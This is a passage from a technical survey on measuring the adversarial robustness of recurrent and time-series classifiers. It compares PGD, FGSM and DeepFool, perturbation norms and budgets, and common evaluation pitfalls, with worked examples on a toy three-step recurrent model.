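| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The strongest attack caused about three times as many errors as FGSM. Robust accuracy therefore means little without the attack's settings, and a gap of two or three points between two networks could come entirely from a difference in the number of restarts.

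The case for PGD as a standard test is based on a different experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss. Croce and Hein's later results mostly agree. Across 43 defended image models, average robust accuracy was only one or two percentage points lower under Auto-PGD than under a well-tuned PGD with momentum. Both studies used image classifiers, though, and a recurrent network with hundreds of steps might have a less regular loss.

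### Choosing the loss

Most implementations use the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the true class. Its gradient is

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

where z_i is the score for class i before conversion to probabilities. If the network is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and every p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing a single answer. Croce and Hein found a published image model in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. PGD barely worked on it until they divided the scores by a constant.

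One alternative is the margin loss, max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, which is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input and keeps a usable gradient when the network is highly confident. Croce and Hein also propose a version that divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores does not change the loss. In their comparison, replacing cross-entropy with either loss reduced average robust accuracy from about 55% to 50%. But cross-entropy gave a slightly stronger attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, leaving 93.2% accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 94.0% for a margin loss.

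For forecasting models, the loss also sets the goal of the attack. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) uses PGD on the past values a model receives, either to raise the forecast error or to push the forecast towards a trajectory the attacker chooses.

### Constraints that come with sequences

An image attack usually has one perturbation budget and may change every pixel. On a sequence, the attacker must choose what the budget covers, and this choice can affect the result more than the number of gradient steps does.

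The perturbation limit can apply to the whole sequence or to each step. Under ℓ∞ the choice makes no difference, because the limit applies to each value separately anyway. Under ℓ2 it makes a large difference, because a limit of ε on each of 784 steps allows a total norm of 28ε. The attacker then also has to project each step's perturbation separately. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) instead limits the average change per time step and lets the attacker perturb only the newest input. At each step PGD searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the attacker makes that change only if the average stays within the limit. The attacker can therefore make a larger change later if earlier changes were small.

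A mask restricts an attack to selected steps or channels. It multiplies the gradient by 1 where changes are allowed and by 0 elsewhere. The mask might allow changes to only one sensor out of six, or only to the part of a recording that has yet to arrive, as in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*. If the mask allows changes only to x_3 in the three-step model, the attack with ε = 0.2 ends at h_3 = 0.1 and fails.

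An attacker can also use the optimisation to select which time steps to perturb. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018) attacks a recurrent video classifier with a penalty that sums the size of the perturbation in each frame, which favours changing only a few frames. The recurrence carried the early changes forward, and the perturbations on the last frames fell to zero. In the three-step model, by contrast, the last input is the most useful to attack, so whether the start or the end of a sequence is more vulnerable depends on the network and how it computes its output.

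**Length and padding.** Long sequences give an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* found short series harder to attack. One data set with only 24 values per series was the second hardest of 85. Those experiments used a convolutional network that averages over time. Extra length may matter much less in a recurrent network where the influence of earlier inputs fades. Adding a hundred earlier inputs to the three-step model would raise the largest possible effect only from 1.75ε to just under 2ε.

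Programs usually pad the shorter sequences in a batch with zeros so that all of them have the same length. If the network reads this padding, an unmasked attack can perturb it and so use time steps that the real signal doesn't have. The mask should therefore be 0 on the padding.

**Valid values.** Suppose the inputs to the three-step model cannot be negative. With ε = 0.2, the attack can then lower them only to (0.2, 0, 0), which gives h_3 = 0.05, so it fails. No attack can succeed with any budget, because non-negative inputs never produce a negative h_3. Digit images have a milder form of this constraint, since black pixels can only become brighter and white ones only darker. The iterative attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* clips only to the budget and not to a range of valid values, so a perturbed series could contain readings that no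 sensor would produce.

Scaling causes a related mistake. Many programs subtract the mean from the data and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST pixels. An attacker who applies ε = 0.1 to the scaled values changes the real pixels by only 0.03. Durgule avoided the problem by attacking unscaled pixels.

**Sampling times.** Continuous-time networks can also take the time of each observation as an input. Most attacks keep the times fixed, but an attacker who can delay a measurement changes how long the state evolves between inputs. With Euler's method, the derivative of each new state with respect to the time step Δt is the rate of change f, so backpropagation also provides this gradient. Changes to the times need their own budget, because seconds and volts are not comparable. The times must also stay in order. The attack in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked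 Temporal Point Processes* (2025) applies to sequences of events. It first reorders the events, then adds noise to the times that is consistent with the new order.

### What an attack costs

Each PGD iteration takes one forward and one backward pass over all T steps. The strongest attack in the MNIST table above computes 2,000 gradients per digit, which on a 784-step recurrent network would take about 1.6 million state updates forwards and as many backwards. A solver that takes six steps per pixel multiplies these counts by six. An ordinary RNN has to compute the steps of a sequence one after another, though it can process many digits in parallel.

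Stopping at the first error saves much of this computation on weak networks but little on robust ones, where most runs use all their iterations. Baronov and colleagues avoid the repeated passes by training a second network to produce the perturbation in one forward pass. This is useful for attacking many series quickly, but it complicates measuring robustness. An attack may fail because the second network learned its task badly, even if the target network is not robust.

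### Where PGD fails on recurrent networks

Saturated units are the most direct cause of failure. A tanh unit whose state is 0.99 passes back only 2% of the gradient, and two such units in a row pass back 0.04%. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh of any number above about 9 rounds to exactly 1, so the slope becomes zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't change any input that can affect the output only through such units. Pintor and colleagues suggest checking whether the norm of the input gradient is zero before running the attack. For a sequence, it makes sense to check this separately at each time step.

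Gradients from early steps can also fade without any saturation. Fading can't be complete in a network that has learned to use those steps. In *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025), a 12-layer network whose Jacobians severely shrank the signal separated two classes of points with only 51% accuracy, about chance. Partial fading is common, but it doesn't shrink a sign step unless the gradient rounds to zero. If each update multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it is still representable in 32-bit after 783 updates, but in 16-bit it rounds to zero after about 160. In an ℓ2 attack, fading concentrates the changes on the late inputs. The attacker can compensate by masking out the late steps in some of the restarts, because normalising the gradient over the early steps alone restores a full-sized step there.

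Running PGD for too few iterations can make a network look robust when it isn't. Pintor and colleagues point to two published defences whose evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues measured the accuracy of a network for colour photographs at 50.0% under 7 steps and 45.8% under 20. The simplest check, from Carlini and colleagues, is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack's success rate rises. This detects an attack that stopped early, but not one that has settled on a poor local maximum, because more steps no longer raise the loss there. In that case, the attacker needs new starting points, a different loss, or a different kind of attack, such as those in the AutoAttack set.

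Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* that PGD can also fail on continuous-time networks because their adaptive solvers can mask gradients.

### Why PGD should match FGSM

FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε from the original input. At the same ε, PGD searches the same set of perturbations but recomputes the gradient at each step, so it should do at least about as well. On the 85 time-series data sets, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and its iterated form by 56.89%. The gap can be much larger when a network has trained on FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large ε, such networks resisted FGSM but had no resistance to PGD.

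The word "about" is necessary because a PGD run may not pass through the point that FGSM reaches. Small steps can end at a nearby local maximum that one large step would jump over. Kurakin and colleagues saw something like this on photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255. Their iterative attack was stronger than FGSM for budgets below 48 but stopped improving above that, while FGSM kept reducing accuracy almost to zero. The iterative attack moved one unit per step and took at most ε + 4 steps, so a pixel whose gradient reversed three times could no longer change by the full ε. At such budgets FGSM makes pictures unrecognisable to people, so its advantage there matters little in practice.

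If FGSM clearly outperforms PGD at small budgets, this suggests a fault in the PGD run. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the iterative attack is probably stuck at a local optimum. A comparison of LSTM, GRU and liquid networks discussed below reports such a result. An evaluator can prevent PGD from doing worse than FGSM by adding the FGSM perturbation to the candidates that PGD chooses from, which takes one extra gradient computation per digit.

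## DeepFool on a sequence

DeepFool moves the input toward the nearest point where the network's prediction changes and returns the distance moved. Unlike PGD, it needs no perturbation budget.

### The step to the nearest boundary

Take a classifier with two classes whose answer is the sign of a single number f(x), and suppose first that f is linear. The boundary between the classes is the flat surface (hyperplane) on which f is zero, and the gradient ∇f is the same everywhere. A perturbation r changes f by ∇f·r, so it reaches the boundary if

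f(x) + ∇f·r = 0

Many perturbations satisfy this, but any part of r at right angles to the gradient adds length without changing f. The shortest solution therefore lies along the gradient:

r = −f(x) ∇f / ‖∇f‖₂²,  ‖r‖₂ = |f(x)| / ‖∇f‖₂

For a nonlinear network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply this formula to the linear approximation at the current point, take the step, and repeat with a new gradient until the sign of f changes. They note that this is Newton's root-finding method applied to one equation with many unknowns. The formula sets the length of each step, so there is no step size to tune.

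With ten digit classes, there are nine boundaries. Let y be the network's prediction for the original sequence and z_k its score for class k. For every other class, DeepFool computes the gap g_k = z_k − z_y and its gradient w_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_y. The distance to the linearised boundary is then |g_k| / ‖w_k‖₂. The class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. If class 8 trails y by 1 point and its gap has a gradient of norm 1, its boundary is at a distance of 1. If class 3 trails by 2 points but its gap has a gradient of norm 4, its boundary is at a distance of 0.5.

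The attack starts from δ = 0 and runs as follows:

1. Run the network over x + δ, and stop if its answer is no longer y.
2. Backpropagate through time from every score to get each w_k.
3. Choose the class l with the nearest linearised boundary.
4. Add |g_l| w_l / ‖w_l‖₂² to δ and return to step 1.

These steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. Software usually also limits the number of iterations. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists such a limit among DeepFool's settings, along with a stopping criterion for updates too small to matter.

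The DeepFool loop compares the network's current prediction with its prediction on the original input and never uses the true label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma et al., 2019) defines the minimal perturbation using the true label, so it is zero for an input the network already misclassifies. DeepFool would push such an input into another class, possibly the correct one. An evaluator should skip these inputs or record their distance as zero.

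### The ℓ∞ version

Under the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation whose largest entry is s can change a linear f by at most s‖∇f‖₁, where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The distance to the boundary and the shortest step are therefore

‖r‖∞ = |f(x)| / ‖∇f‖₁,  r = −(f(x) / ‖∇f‖₁) · sign(∇f)

With several classes, the distance in step 3 becomes |g_k| / ‖w_k‖₁, so the attack can select a different class than the ℓ2 version would. With two classes, the step has the same direction as in FGSM, but DeepFool calculates its length.

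### DeepFool on the three-step model

The model h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t gives h_3 = 0.3 for the input (0.4, 0.2, 0.1), with gradient (0.25, 0.5, 1). The squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient is 1.3125, so

r = −(0.3 / 1.3125) × (0.25, 0.5, 1) ≈ (−0.057, −0.114, −0.229)

and ‖r‖₂ = 0.262. This brings h_3 exactly to zero, and the overshoot of 2% takes it to −0.006. Because the model is linear, one step is enough and the distance is exact. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.3 / 1.75 = 0.171, reached by lowering all three inputs by that amount. That explains the earlier PGD results on this model, where the attack failed with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and succeeded with 0.2.

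Checking ℓ2 DeepFool's output against an ℓ∞ budget makes the model look more robust than it is. The ℓ2 perturbation here has a largest entry of 0.229, so it exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, even though a different perturbation within that budget causes an error.

Limits on the input values complicate the calculation. Suppose no input may fall below −0.1. The ℓ2 step takes x_3 to −0.129, and clipping it back to −0.1 leaves h_3 at 0.029, still positive. DeepFool then needs several more steps to bring h_3 to zero. The shortest permitted perturbation is (−0.08, −0.16, −0.2), with norm 0.268, and a single projection that respects the limits finds it.

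### What goes wrong in a nonlinear recurrent network

If the final state of the three-step model passes through a tanh, so that f = tanh(h_3), and the inputs are five times as large, the state becomes 1.5 and the true ℓ2 margin is 1.31. The tanh has a slope of only 0.18 there, and DeepFool divides by the gradient, so its first step has norm 4.37. This step crosses the boundary, so the attack stops with a perturbation more than three times as long as necessary.

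Saturation can therefore stall PGD by making the gradient too small to use, while it makes DeepFool take too large a step and report an inflated margin. If the gradient is exactly zero, DeepFool also fails, because its formula divides by zero. Rescaling the scores does not affect DeepFool, because multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the gaps and their gradients by the same factor and leaves the distances unchanged. This holds only if DeepFool uses the scores rather than probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1 as tanh does near its limits.

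The direction can also be wrong, because changing an early input alters the slopes at all later steps. If a perturbation raises the factor at each of 783 updates by 0.1%, the first pixel's influence on the final state more than doubles. A linear approximation at the original input captures none of this increase.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, give a condition under which two-class DeepFool converges to a boundary point. If there is a boundary point within distance ε of the input, the gradient's norm is at least ζ everywhere within that distance, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then DeepFool converges when ε < (ζ/β)². In a recurrent network, vanishing gradients lower ζ and the long product of Jacobians can raise β, so the condition may hold only for inputs very close to the boundary. Even when it holds, the boundary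 point DeepFool finds may not be the nearest.

Two checks that take little compute can reveal a poor result. The first is to shrink the perturbation until the network returns to its original prediction. In the tanh example this recovers the true margin, because the perturbation's direction was right. On an image network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations typically still worked when scaled down to about 90% of their length.

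The second check is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient of the score gap at the boundary. It should be 1 for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation, which is perpendicular to the boundary and so parallel to the gradient, unless limits on the input values interfere. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured an average of 0.89 for a small image network, but 0.14 and 0.21 for two larger ones, so most of DeepFool's perturbation ran along the boundary instead of towards it. They didn't test recurrent networks, but anyone with the attack code can compute this cosine with one more gradient.

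### Turning distances into success rates

DeepFool returns one distance per input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each perturbation's ℓ2 norm by the norm of the image, then averaged the ratios. For a small convolutional network on MNIST the average was 0.2, meaning the perturbation's norm was on average a fifth of the image's. Other studies report the mean or median norm without that division, so their figures can't be compared directly with these ratios.

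The success rate at a budget ε is the share of inputs with a distance of at most ε. In the notation of Cinà and colleagues, for a data set of n inputs with distances d_i,

success rate(ε) = (number of inputs with d_i ≤ ε) / n

The median distance is the budget at which half the attacks succeed, but the mean distance doesn't determine the success rate at any particular budget. For example, four digits might have distances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 in one network and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 in another. Both means are 1, but at a budget of 0.5 the success rate is 0% in the first network and 75% in the second.

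One DeepFool run gives a distance for each input, and these distances determine the success rate at every budget. Repeated PGD runs can also produce distances. For each image, Cinà and colleagues doubled PGD's budget after a failure or halved it after a success until they had bracketed the smallest budget that worked, then narrowed the range by binary search.

#### Why the cap matters

Without a cap, DeepFool keeps going until the model's answer changes, so it should fool nearly every input. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, one implementation of the ℓ2 version fooled every image on four of five networks and 92.8% on the fifth, while another implementation of the same attack fooled only 78% to 95%. If an uncapped run succeeds on only 40% of inputs, the likely causes are zero gradients, a bug or too few iterations, and the success rate is very weak evidence about robustness. Zhang, Avrithis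 and colleagues (2019) point out in *Walking on the Edge* that when white-box attacks almost always succeed, the size of the perturbation is typically all that matters in evaluating them. Accordingly, Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks*, list the average size of the changes beside each success rate for DeepFool and four other attacks.

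When DeepFool's iterations are capped, its success rate measures how well a few linear approximations describe the network, rather than the distance to an error. DeepFool fools any linear model in one step, however large the margin, so a very robust linear model would have a success rate of 100% after a single iteration. A strongly curved network with tiny margins might need ten iterations and look more robust.

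Capping the perturbation norm gives DeepFool a success rate that can be compared with PGD's, and the cap can be applied in two ways. The simpler way is to count every perturbation longer than ε as a failure. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who limit their attack to ten iterations, instead rescale the perturbation to the budget and check the model's answer again. In the tanh example with a budget of 2, DeepFool's perturbation has norm 4.37, so it fails under the first method. After rescaling, it still exceeds the true margin of 1.31 and succeeds. Studies of recurrent networks, including that of Erichson and colleagues on continuous-time models, therefore need to state which cap they applied to DeepFool.

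### The cost of a run

A DeepFool step on a digit takes ten backward passes, compared with one for a PGD step, because it needs the gradient of every class's score. For a sequence of 784 pixels, one DeepFool iteration requires 784 state updates forwards and 7,840 backwards. The ten backward passes can share the stored states and run in parallel if memory allows.

DeepFool makes up for this by stopping early. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that it needed fewer than three iterations on image networks. With ten classes, that is under 30 backward passes, compared with 40 for a typical PGD run. Recurrent networks may well take more iterations, for the reasons above. With many classes, an attacker can search only those with the highest scores, or fix one candidate class in advance so that each step needs only the gradient of a single score gap. A two-class detector, such as one that separates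 normal from abnormal signals, already needs only one gradient per step.

### Successors and rankings

DeepFool has no mechanism that pulls the perturbation back towards the original input, and several later attacks add one. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep the linear approximation in their attack, FAB. At each iteration FAB projects both the current point x_i and the original input x onto the linearised boundary, respecting the limits on input values, and combines the two results:

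x_{i+1} = (1 − α) · P(x_i) + α · P(x)

P is the projection, and α is the current point's distance to the linearised boundary divided by the sum of both points' distances, capped at 0.1 on MNIST. FAB also steps slightly beyond the boundary. After each success it moves a tenth of the way back to x and continues, and at the end it searches the line between x and its best result for a misclassified point closer to x. It can also restart from random points. In a test on a robust MNIST network, each of these additions improved on DeepFool.

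Across six networks for digits and small photographs, each tested at five ℓ2 budgets, robust accuracy averaged 56.1% under DeepFool, 44.9% under PGD with 100 restarts and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst case, accuracy under DeepFool was 91.4 percentage points higher than under the best attack, so DeepFool greatly overestimated that network's robustness. PGD's largest gap was 64.8 points. On larger photographs, however, PGD did slightly better than FAB under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

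DDN (decoupled direction and norm) takes a different approach. It follows the gradient as PGD does, but puts each new point on an ℓ2 sphere around the input, which it shrinks after a success and enlarges after a failure. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends this idea to other norms. SuperDeepFool keeps DeepFool's steps and adds a projection whenever they cross the boundary, which turns the perturbation towards the gradient there. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared them on an ordinary network for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and on a robust one for MNIST:

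| Attack | Median ℓ2, photographs | Gradients | Median ℓ2, robust MNIST | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 5.31 | 43 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 1.46 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 3.34 | 10,000 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 1.37 | 52 |

DeepFool's median perturbation was nearly three times the smallest median on the photographs and about four times SuperDeepFool's on the digits. On a robust network for large photographs, the ratio was only 1.7. DeepFool thus overestimates margins by different amounts on different networks. If it measures a margin twice as large on one recurrent network as on another, its error could account for the whole difference.

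The AttackBench comparison by Cinà and colleagues produced a similar ranking. Its optimality score compares an attack's success over all budgets with that of an ideal attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any tested method found for each image. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, DDN and Auto-PGD scored 92.9% and FMN 90.8%, while DeepFool scored 40.6% in its better implementation. Some of the researchers behind AttackBench had helped develop DDN and FMN, but Auto-PGD came from another group and scored as well as DDN. DeepFool still takes very little computation. Against the undefended network, its original code needed about 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image and scored 67.2%, whereas DDN used 1,000 of each and scored 98%.

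The single-step attack, FGSM, did surprisingly well. With a search for the best budget on each image, it scored 62.9% under ℓ∞ against DeepFool's 46.8%, and its ℓ2 counterpart came within three points of DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that DeepFool's perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's under ℓ2. But they gave FGSM one budget for the whole data set, large enough to fool 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than they needed to be. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

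DeepFool also did far worse than its average on one network, whose defence obfuscates its gradients. It fooled the network on 100% of the images, but its perturbations were so much larger than necessary that its optimality was 0.9%. FAB, which relies on the same linear approximation, scored 1.2%, and Auto-PGD scored 95.8%. All these rankings come from image classifiers, but DeepFool could have the same problem on a recurrent network with unreliable gradients, fooling it on every input with perturbations too large to be useful.

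## Perturbation norms, budgets and success rates

A success rate means little unless readers know how large a perturbation the attacker could use, which requires a norm, a budget ε and the units of the input values. Erichson and colleagues did not state the budget in their 2020 comparison of continuous-time networks, so their success rates are hard to compare with those in other papers. Even when the budget is stated, the same value can allow a weak attack on one data set and a strong one on another.

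### Norms and sequence length

For a perturbation δ of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of a perturbation are equal if only one value changes, and the ℓ2 norm is √n times the ℓ∞ norm if all n values change by the same amount. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 therefore permits an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.8 on a digit of 784 pixels, 0.49 on a series of 24 values and 12.6 on a second of speech with 16,000 samples. For a given ℓ∞ budget, this limit depends only on the number of values, so it is the same for a digit whether the network reads it in 784 steps of one pixel or 98 steps of eight.

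Sampling the same signal twice as often doubles the number of samples, n. A perturbation that raises the whole curve by 0.1 keeps the same ℓ∞ norm, but its ℓ2 norm grows by a factor of √2, so a fixed ℓ2 budget becomes stricter as the sampling rate rises. Dividing the ℓ2 norm by √n gives the root-mean-square change, which is easier to compare across sequences of different lengths.

An ℓ2 budget of 2.8 lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by 0.1, change 16 pixels by 0.7, or turn seven black pixels white. The most damaging choice depends on the network. In a single unit h_t = w h_{t−1} + x_t that reads 784 inputs, setting w = 1 gives every input a weight of 1 in the final state. Adding 0.1 to each input then shifts that state by 78.4, the largest shift possible with an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. With w = 0.9, the weights add up to 10, so the same uniform perturbation shifts the state by 1.0. The best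 perturbation of equal ℓ2 norm falls mostly on the last ten steps and shifts the state by 6.4, if the input values have no limits.

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and an ℓ2 budget of 2.8 are therefore equally strong against the unit with perfect memory, but the ℓ2 budget is more than six times as strong as the ℓ∞ budget against the forgetful unit. No single conversion factor makes the two budgets equivalent for all networks, so a comparison of architectures with different memories should include both norms.

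The choice of norm affects how smooth a perturbation is and how sparse, meaning how few values it is concentrated on. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) varied p from 1 to 2 and found that perturbations generally became smoother as p rose. They were sparsest at about p = 1.3, although p = 1 is the usual choice for sparse perturbations.

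### What ε means after normalisation

Most programs rescale a signal before passing it to the network, and ε may refer to the values before or after rescaling. In tests on phishing pages and network traffic, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*) scaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their largest budget, 0.3, is therefore 0.3 standard deviations, which is a different amount in each feature's original units.

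Many time-series programs normalise each window of a signal by that window's own mean and standard deviation. The same ε then permits a larger change to the raw signal in a window with a high standard deviation than in one with a low standard deviation. A normalised window always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an attacker who changes just one normalised value creates an input that no raw signal could have produced.

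In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) measured how much robust accuracy depends on which altered inputs are counted. They tested a convolutional network at CERN that classifies windows of data from two radiation detectors to help operators align a crystal that steers stray particles out of the beam. The network classifies 93.9% of unaltered windows correctly. When PGD changed the normalised values directly by up to 0.12 each, including the zeros that pad short windows, the attack software calculated a robust accuracy of 9.5%. Robust accuracy was 76.7% when Fink and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the altered window respected the padding and each detector's limits and still fooled the complete program.

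They also ran PGD on the raw signal, with gradients passing through the normalisation. The attacker could add a disturbance of up to 0.10 standard deviations shared by both detectors, plus up to 0.02 of separate noise in each. Robust accuracy was 79.4% with or without the check, so most of the apparent weakness came from inputs that the detectors could never produce. The MNIST pixel-scaling mistake described earlier instead makes a network look stronger than it is.

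### From one budget to a curve

The most common summary is robust accuracy at a single ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counted 22 publications on adversarial robustness at three machine-learning conferences, and 12 of them had results for only one budget. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed looking at all budgets together. Let d(x) be the margin of x, or 0 if the network already misclassifies x. The curve is then

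ρ(ε) = share of inputs with d(x) > ε

The curve of accuracy against perturbation budget starts at the clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered inputs) and never rises as the budget grows. Real attacks find perturbations at least as large as d(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction for x, so a measured curve lies on or above the true one.

The curves of two networks can cross, in which case the choice of ε determines which network looks better. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 defended networks for small photographs, and 17 moved by at least five places when the ℓ2 budget was varied. Those networks had been trained against several different norms, which may make their curves cross more often than those of, for example, three recurrent networks with the same training.

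Rajhans and Khawarev compress the curve into one number, the Robustness Index:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

The index is the average height of the accuracy curve up to ε_max. It is estimated by measuring accuracy at ten budgets and joining the points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule). The accuracies that Deka and colleagues measured for a plain RNN on digits give an index of 0.32 with ε_max = 0.3 and 0.62 with ε_max = 0.1, for the same network and attack. Indices are therefore comparable only if they use the same ε_max.

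The index also equals the average smallest perturbation divided by ε_max, with values above ε_max counted as ε_max. The two networks compared earlier had distances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four digits in one case and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 in the other. With ε_max = 1, their indices are 1.00 and 0.33. With ε_max = 4, both are 0.25, because the second network's one very robust digit makes up for its three fragile ones. The median smallest perturbation, which is 1 for the first network and 0.1 for the second, doesn't depend on ε_max, but it also doesn't reflect how fragile the worst inputs are. For the plain RNN, the median is about 0.07.

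Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing ε_max by hand. They define a hypothetical best network by taking, for each input, the largest distance found on any network in the comparison. A real network's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the hypothetical network's curve. The disadvantage is that adding one strong network to the comparison can lower the other networks' scores.

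A weak attack inflates all of these summaries. On network-traffic records, Rajhans and Khawarev measured an index of 0.713 under FGSM and 0.761 under PGD, so the iterative attack looked weaker than the single-step one. They attributed this to clipping at small budgets. The step size may also be a cause. Ten PGD steps of 0.01 from the original input can change a value by at most 0.1, but the budgets went up to 0.3, so over two thirds of the range a larger budget could not strengthen the attack. With steps of 0.1, the index under PGD fell to 0.674.

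### Removing the clean errors

Robust accuracy also reflects the errors that the network makes without an attack. To remove them, and assuming that the attack never corrects a wrong answer, calculate

success rate = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

Suppose one network classifies 99% of unaltered inputs correctly and 80% under attack, while another classifies 70% and 63% correctly. The first has the higher robust accuracy, but the attack succeeds on 19% of the inputs that network originally classified correctly, compared with 10% for the second. Attacks have a success rate of 0% against a network that gives the same answer to every input, so the success rate should be reported with the clean accuracy.

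Published success rates sometimes mix results on correctly classified inputs with results on misclassified ones. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) attacked LSTMs trained on ten time-series datasets. On ECG200, a two-class heartbeat dataset, the LSTM classified 74 of 100 test heartbeats correctly. The listed success rate is also 74.00% for DeepFool, AutoAttack and HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's predicted classes. Each attack probably flipped all 100 predictions, making the 74 correct ones wrong and the 26 wrong ones right. The success rate on correctly classified heartbeats would then be 100%. On two other two-class datasets, the highest success rates of the standard attacks also match the clean accuracy, at 93.33% and 96.50%.

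The success rates in this comparison also don't measure perturbation size. Averaged over the ten collections, DeepFool succeeded on 81.58% of the series and Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predictions, on 79.01%. But DeepFool's perturbations averaged 21.45% of the data's range, compared with 3.04% for Boundary Attack. This is some evidence that DeepFool greatly overestimates margins on LSTMs, as it does on image networks.

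### Score gap and sensitivity

DeepFool's formula for the ℓ∞ margin, |f(x)| / ‖∇f‖₁, divides the score gap (how far the network's answer is ahead of the alternative) by the sensitivity (the most that the score can change per unit of perturbation). A change of architecture can affect both. In the three-step model h_t = w h_{t−1} + x_t, raising w from 0.5 to 0.9 has these effects:

| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
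|---|---|---|
| Gradient of h_3 | (0.25, 0.5, 1) | (0.81, 0.9, 1) |
| ℓ1 norm of the gradient | 1.75 | 2.71 |
| h_3 for input (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.604 |
| ℓ∞ margin of that input | 0.171 | 0.223 |
| h_3 for input (−0.4, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.356 |
| ℓ∞ margin of that input | 0.286 | 0.131 |

On the first input, the model with the larger weight is 55% more sensitive but harder to fool. All three values support the answer "positive", and the larger weight retains more of the early ones, which doubles the score gap. In the second input, the first value counts against the answer, so retaining more of it shrinks the gap. Sensitivity still rises, and the margin falls by more than half. At a budget of 0.2, each model withstands the attack on one input and fails on the other, so their robust accuracies are equal. Better memory can therefore increase or reduce robustness, depending on whether the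 early values support the answer.

In a nonlinear network, the gradient changes with the input, but a Lipschitz constant L for the score gap still gives a lower bound on the margin. A perturbation of norm R can reduce the gap by at most L · R, so the margin is at least the gap divided by L. A small L does not by itself imply a large margin, because dividing all of a network's scores by ten also divides L by ten and leaves every margin unchanged. Designs that limit how much the input can change a hidden state should therefore be judged by their score gaps as well.

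### A robustness gap that depended on the norm

The choice of norm can decide a comparison between networks, as it did in a study of image classifiers. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one six-layer convolutional network on the correct labels, as usual. They trained another with the same architecture to pick a class, often at random, and learn only from a reward for correct picks. On unaltered small photographs, the two reached 90.7% and 88.5% accuracy, respectively. Under ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 7, the ordinary network fell to 5.00% while the reward-trained one kept 55.77%, a gap of about 51 points. Under ℓ∞ PGD with a budget of 8/255, the gap was 2.4 points.

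These photographs have 3,072 values each, so the norm conversion allows a direct comparison of the two attacks:

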